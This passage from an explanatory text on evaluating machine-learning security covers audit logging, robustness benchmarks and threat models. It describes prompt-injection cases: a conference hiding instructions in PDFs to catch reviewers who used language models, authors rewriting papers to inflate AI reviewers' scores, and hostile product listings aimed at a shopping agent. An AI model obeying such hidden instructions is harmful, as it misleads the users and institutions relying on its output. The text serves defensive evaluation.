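1. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They added a hidden instruction to the PDF, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
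3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the instruction.

The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 per cent of all reviews. Authors had nominated reviewers in return for having their own papers reviewed, and the conference rejected 497 papers because the nominated reviewer had broken the agreement. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

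A program searched every review, so q was 100 per cent, and a reviewer who pasted in a model's answer was unlikely to escape by luck. But d was well below 100 per cent. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, and a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the review. The method was public for almost the entire review period, so Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may have caught only the most careless offenders.

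Authors can also try to influence AI reviewers without leaving an instruction for anyone to find. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) studies changes only to a paper's presentation, such as adding a passage on the importance of its results. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points in one experiment. Lin cites an experiment in which explicit manipulation raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The experiments differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an author might well accept a smaller gain from a rewrite that nobody can distinguish from ordinary editing. An auditor who found the rewrite would also struggle to show that the author had done anything wrong.

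### What to keep for the auditor

Auditors can find only what the operator has stored. Murray's program found no hidden instructions in the papers accepted by ICML in 2025, although the organisers had found some in those papers. The program may have missed them, or the authors may have removed them from the final versions. A later audit would need the files as first submitted.

An operator who wants later audits to work should keep several records of each input.

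| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The raw input, exactly as it arrived | Whether it contains hidden text or altered bytes |
| The text or picture the model received | Whether earlier software added or removed anything |
| A picture of the input as a person would see it | Whether a reviewer could have noticed the change |
| The decision, the score and the version of the model | Whether the decision matches the input, and whether the attack still works |
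| The account and the time | Which other inputs may come from the same attacker |

Extracted text is a poor substitute for the raw file. Murray found that a common extraction program ignores text placed outside a PDF page's outer boundary, although ChatGPT could still read it. An operator who stored only that program's output would have no record of an instruction hidden there. The raw file isn't always enough either, because a web page can load material from other sites that later changes or disappears.

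The log should also record any changes the operator makes. In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer saw one of these instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document. He blamed the authors and initially rejected their paper, but withdrew the accusation after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. Auer could have settled the matter at once if he had had access to the authors' original file.

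Keeping every raw input for a while is much more useful than keeping only the 1 per cent that auditors examine. In the earlier example, auditors discover the conspicuous attack after 111 attempts on average. With a full log, they can then search everything the system has received for the same trick, find most of the other 110 attempts, and reverse any payments that are still reversible.

A system that receives a million 200-kilobyte inputs a day would accumulate 18 terabytes of raw inputs in 90 days. Many companies can afford to store that much, but the files may contain personal data, and some will contain working malware. Keeping only a digital fingerprint of each file could reduce both risks. However, an ordinary fingerprint identifies only exact copies of known files, so an attacker can defeat it by changing a single byte.

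## Evaluating attacks and defences under the chosen limits

An operator can learn from a log only about attacks that have already happened. To find weaknesses first, the operator has to attack the system in a test, and the tester should have the same freedom as a real attacker. If a guard would stop anyone in a grotesque mask, the tester can leave such masks out. If nobody is watching, the tester should include them. A test that allows only changes of up to eight brightness steps measures how the system handles small changes, so a high score doesn't establish that the system is secure against someone who can wear a mask.

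### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and Roli recommend that any thorough security test include a security evaluation curve, which plots a model's accuracy, or an attack's success, as the attacker's budget grows. A test at one budget gives only one point on this curve. An accuracy curve starts at the model's accuracy with no attack and falls as the attacker is able to change more. An evaluator can then read the accuracy at the largest budget the attacker actually has.

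The figures in this table are invented. They give the accuracy of two picture filters when an attacker can change each pixel by up to a given number of brightness steps.

| Budget in brightness steps | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 88% |
| 8 | 72% | 66% |
| 16 | 35% | 51% |
| 32 | 4% | 30% |
| 64 | 0% | 12% |

The curves cross between 8 and 16 steps. A benchmark that limits changes to 8 steps would rank Filter 1 first, but an operator whose attacker can make changes of 32 steps should prefer Filter 2. Even with Filter 2, seven in ten attacks would succeed, so the operator probably needs another kind of defence as well.

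Biggio and Roli describe a defence that a test limited to small perturbations would have overrated. They attacked the vision system of a humanoid robot that recognises 28 household objects. One version of the system rejected any picture whose internal features were far from those of its training pictures. This rule helped against small perturbations, though it caused some extra errors when there was no attack. It stopped helping against larger perturbations, because the altered picture's features became indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker wanted the robot to see, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object to a person.

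For many unattended pipelines, the budget should be measured in something the attacker is short of, which could be money, hours or attempts, rather than in brightness steps. The earlier tests of Gmail's file scanner used changed bytes, and those of phishing detectors used units of effort.

### Scores on the standard benchmark

The best-known leaderboard for small perturbations is *RobustBench* (2020). It scores image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, some of which use the model's parameters. The score is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. This is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might fool the model more often. *RobustBench* therefore invites outsiders to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

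*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary models not trained against attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs with 10 and 100 labels respectively, and ImageNet contains larger photographs with 1,000 labels.

| Pictures and budget | Robust models | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, attacked | Best ordinary model, no attack |
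|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

In the most popular setting, CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the leading model correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of clean images and 75.28 per cent of attacked ones. Its method, from *MeanSparse* (2024), starts with a network that already has some robustness and blocks small variations in its internal features around their average values.

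Researchers have raised the score from 46 per cent in 2017, but progress has slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 74 per cent in 2024, and none of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison under these rules is newer than that. Bartoldson's group estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 leading AI chips.

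The best model still fails on about a quarter of small photographs when an attacker makes changes that many people would miss. These scores don't directly measure how well models resist an attacker with looser limits.

### Larger and unfamiliar changes

The digit classifier from Mądry's group, the leader in 2018, got every picture wrong when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background freely. They counted every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit as background. A perturbation budget large enough to include these changes would also have included pictures of other digits, so better defences under the standard rules were unlikely to help against this attack.

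Their other attack, the randomly drawn line, took a median of six queries to succeed. If every line had the same chance of working, that chance would be about 11 per cent. A site that banned an account after its first rejected picture would stop most of these attempts, at least until the attacker opened another account.

More recent models have similar weaknesses. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested leaderboard models against an attacker who can change at most 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, to any colour. The strongest attacks reduced accuracy to below 10 per cent for two of these models, one trained against L∞ attacks and the other against L2 attacks. A model trained against changes to a few pixels kept about a third of its answers. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten leaderboard models lost an average of 23.5 percentage points when the test counted the worst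 result across several distance measures.

Training harder for the benchmark can make a model worse at resisting other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) created attacks that add fog, snow or a striped pattern to a photograph, or distort it through its JPEG compression. They added two existing attacks and tested models that had not trained on any of these. Each score covers six sizes of change, and a score of 100 means that the model did as well as models trained against that attack.

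| L∞ budget in training | Accuracy, no attack | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 steps | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carries over, since every trained model beat the untrained one against unfamiliar attacks. But raising the training budget from 8 to 16 steps improved the score against L∞ attacks and lowered the score against unfamiliar attacks. Someone who chose a model by its L∞ score alone would pick the 16-step model, which is worse than the 4-step model in both other columns.

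Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train a model to withstand any change to a picture that a person would not notice. They measured the distance between two pictures by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and trained the model against changes that were small by this measure. They then tested it on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on, and counted a picture as correct only if the model withstood all five. The model scored 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for L2 training and 0.5 per cent for L∞ training.

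That is a large improvement, but it only covers attackers who have to avoid notice. A bright patch stuck on a picture falls outside the threat model because people can see it. It is also uncertain how well the distance matches human eyesight. Laidlaw's group found good agreement in their own study, but Sen and colleagues found that measures of this type did worse than simple distances in the perception experiment described earlier.

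*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which attacks don't need to be stealthy. The model must classify each picture as a bird or a bicycle, but may abstain. Attackers have the model's code and parameters and can submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously considers a clear bird or a clear bicycle. A single confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first defence to last 90 days wins. The model must also classify at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that it can't win by always abstaining.

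These rules suit a moderation filter, whose attacker needs people to recognise the content. They are too narrow for a face lock, because an attacker can hold up coloured noise that isn't a clear picture of anything. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied such pictures in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a network assigned more than 90 per cent confidence to a class such as "cat".

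They then estimated in how many independent directions such pictures can vary. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the pictures an ordinary network classed as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with only 10 to 20 for real photographs of cats. Because the volume of a set usually grows exponentially with the number of directions, almost everything the network would confidently call a cat looks meaningless to a person. The number of directions was lower for the more robust of the 18 networks they compared, but even the best network was still far from matching human perception. The owner of an unattended system that has to refuse meaningless inputs should therefore include searches that start from noise in the evaluation, and shouldn't expect a high benchmark score to predict their result.

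### Ordinary inputs as attacks

An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. In the test-set attack described earlier, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. If the model gets a fraction e of them wrong, this takes 1/e attempts on average.

Training for robustness usually makes a model weaker against this attacker, because it raises e, the error rate on clean pictures. Bunzel found that robust models on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average robust model gets 12.5 per cent of clean pictures wrong, so it fails after about eight of them, while its ordinary counterpart lasts for about 20.

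Gilmer and colleagues show that the attack takes little skill. Their examples are based on tweets about "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. People had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Goodfellow, a co-author, qualifies this argument in the same paper. He argues that security depends on whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them on other models, so a rare error that anyone can reproduce on demand may be worse than a common one that appears at random. This is a reasonable objection to judging security by the error rate alone. A tester can address it by running the test-set attack alongside the others and recording how many attempts each takes.

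### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

Suppose a defence scores 60 per cent when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, and 70 per cent when the attacker can change it by up to 32. Every picture that fooled the model in the first test is also allowed in the second, so the true score in the second test can't be above 60 per cent, and the tester's search must have missed some attacks.

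Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion. It also occurs when a model seems more resistant to an attacker who knows its parameters than to one who doesn't, or when causing any error seems harder than causing a specific one. On a security evaluation curve, it appears as a stretch where accuracy rises with the attacker's budget. A small rise may be chance if the tester used different pictures for each point, but a large one means the tester should improve the attack before trusting any of the results.

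Inversion is a particular risk for anyone who drops the invisibility limit, because a much larger set of inputs is harder to search. The simplest precaution is to run several attacks, including the weaker ones, and count an input as safe only if the model withstands all of them. A model that withstands each of two attacks on 60 per cent of inputs may withstand both on as few as 20 per cent. The choice of attack can also make a large difference. In the 20-pixel experiment, some attacks left the specially trained model with more than 70 per cent accuracy, about twice its accuracy under the strongest attack.

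### Whether robustness is worth its cost

Suppose model A gets 95 per cent of clean inputs right and none of those with small adversarial changes. Model B gets 85 per cent and 60 per cent. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, their overall accuracies are:

**A: 95 × (1 − a)**

**B: 85 × (1 − a) + 60 × a**

B loses 10 points on each clean input and gains 60 on each attack. If a is the fraction of inputs that are attacks, B is better when 60a is greater than 10(1 − a). This means a must be more than 10/70, or 14.3 per cent, and few systems receive that many attacks.

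If attackers can make visible changes that reduce both models' accuracy to zero, B loses its 60-point advantage on attacked inputs and is never better, however common attacks are. If a tenth of attackers still keep to small changes, B gains only 6 points per attack on average, and attacks would have to make up more than 62.5 per cent of all inputs for B to be better.

The calculation weights all mistakes equally, although missing an attack often does more harm than an error on an ordinary input. If it does 100 times as much harm, B is better against small changes once attacks exceed about 0.17 per cent of inputs. But no weighting makes B better when both models fail on every attack.

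The result also depends on the model chosen for comparison. The current benchmark leader scores 93.6 per cent on clean pictures and 75.28 per cent under attack. Compared with an ordinary network in Salvatore's study that scored 94.78 and 0 per cent, its break-even share of attacks is about 1.5 per cent. Compared with the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5 per cent on clean pictures and presumably near zero under attack, the share is about 7.3 per cent. Bunzel argues that papers on defences should report this kind of comparison, since a buyer who sees only the robust model's scores can't tell how much accuracy on clean pictures it gives up.

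### What attackers can reach in practice

Testers also have to make an assumption about the attacker's access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1 per cent reported access that would allow a white-box attack, while 34.6 per cent reported access that would allow a black-box attack, which doesn't require the model's parameters.

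The table compares the number of queries an outsider can make with the smallest number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

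Most companies in the survey allowed very few queries or set no limit, while most of the research assumed something in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. That is true of access, but the invisibility limit is too strict. A typical study may give attackers parameters they would never see, yet forbid them to draw a line across the picture. The line attack takes a median of six queries, so it would fit within most limits of fewer than 100.

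The survey dates from 2023, relies on what participants said about their own systems, and covers only the access that companies give to outsiders, so it leaves out stolen models and dishonest employees. Operators should check their own system instead of assuming it is typical. For example, Google had published the parameters of the model used in Gmail's file scanner.

### Three threat models

The three statements below put these choices into a form another team could test. The systems and figures are invented. The first statement is about a picture-sharing site with a filter that blocks banned content.

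| Part | Unattended upload filter |
|---|---|
| Observers | Nobody sees a picture before the site publishes it. Viewers can report it later, and staff remove reported pictures within a day. |
| Limits | Any picture file of up to 10 megabytes in which people can still recognise the banned content. An account can upload 20 pictures a day and learns only whether the site accepted each one. |
| Error | The site publishes a picture that at least four of five human judges consider banned. |
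| Attacks to run | Unaltered banned pictures; cropping, lines, patches and recolouring; a search for the most confident error with no limit on pixel changes. |
| Results to report | Share of banned pictures published within 1, 5 and 20 attempts; share of permitted pictures blocked. |

The unlimited search may need the model's parameters, which this attacker doesn't have. The tester should run it both with the parameters and through the upload form. The first result shows what could happen if the parameters leaked, and the second is closer to the present risk.

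An attack on an agent that acts on a screen should be judged by what the agent does. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) judges attacks by where the agent's click lands, though it still limits perturbations to 16/255. If a user is watching, the test also has to measure whether the user stops the click in time.

| Part | Shopping agent watched by its user |
|---|---|
| Observers | The user sees the browser window and has to approve each purchase. The shop's staff don't check what sellers post. |
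| Limits | The attacker controls the text and picture of one product listing, and doesn't know the user's request. |
| Error | The agent completes an action that the user didn't ask for, and the user doesn't prevent it. |
| Attacks to run | Hidden instructions; visible instructions that fit the task; pictures with small changes and with unlimited ones. |
| Results to report | Share of attacks the agent attempts; share of those that users stop; share of honest tasks that users interrupt. |

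This statement doesn't rule out visible attacks, even though someone is watching. The tester measures how many of them users catch while shopping as usual, without knowing when an attack will come. If users stop nearly all the visible attacks, later tests can focus on subtle ones.

The third system pays small insurance claims automatically, and auditors check some of them afterwards.

| Part | Claims system with sampled audits |
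|---|---|
| Observers | No person sees a claim before payment. Auditors examine a random 2 per cent a week later, with the original files. |
| Limits | Any photographs and text, for claims of up to $800. Discovery closes the account and leads to an attempt to recover the money. |
| Error | The system pays a claim that the facts don't support. |
| Attacks to run | For a single claim, the most confident error, however odd it looks. For repeated claims, versions that are also designed to get past an auditor. |
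| Results to report | Share of false claims paid; share that auditors recognise when they examine them; expected loss before discovery; share of honest claims refused. |

The tester can put the two shares into the sampling model from the discussion of audits. If the system pays every false claim and auditors recognise nine out of ten that they examine, a fraudster can expect to submit about 56 claims before discovery, worth roughly $44,000. With an attack that auditors recognise only one time in ten, the fraudster can expect to submit 500 claims, worth $400,000. For this system, lowering the payment limit or auditing more claims may reduce losses more than making the model more robust.

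### Where a small-budget test is the right one

Developers can use small perturbations to debug a model. If a change of two brightness steps switches the model's label from "cat" to "truck", the model is relying on something that has little to do with cats, and the developer can look at which pixels mattered. Biggio and Roli object to minimum-distance attacks in security tests but consider them well suited to studying how sensitive a model is.

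Researchers who compare training methods also need a test that is quick to run and the same for everyone. With such a test, MeanSparse could add its method to existing networks, rerun the standard attacks and attribute the difference in score to the method. A test with human judges and an open-ended set of inputs would be slower, and two teams might get different results because one had more inventive attackers.

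A small budget is often the only practical choice for formal guarantees. A proof has to cover every input in a set, so the set needs an exact mathematical description, such as "every picture within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of the original". "Every picture in which people can recognise banned content" is not exact enough.

A small perturbation budget can be right for security when an attentive person sees every input in time to act and would reject a visible change. Evaluators should then set the budget by testing what that person notices when inputs are displayed as they would normally see them, because the usual 8/255 is a poor guide to that.
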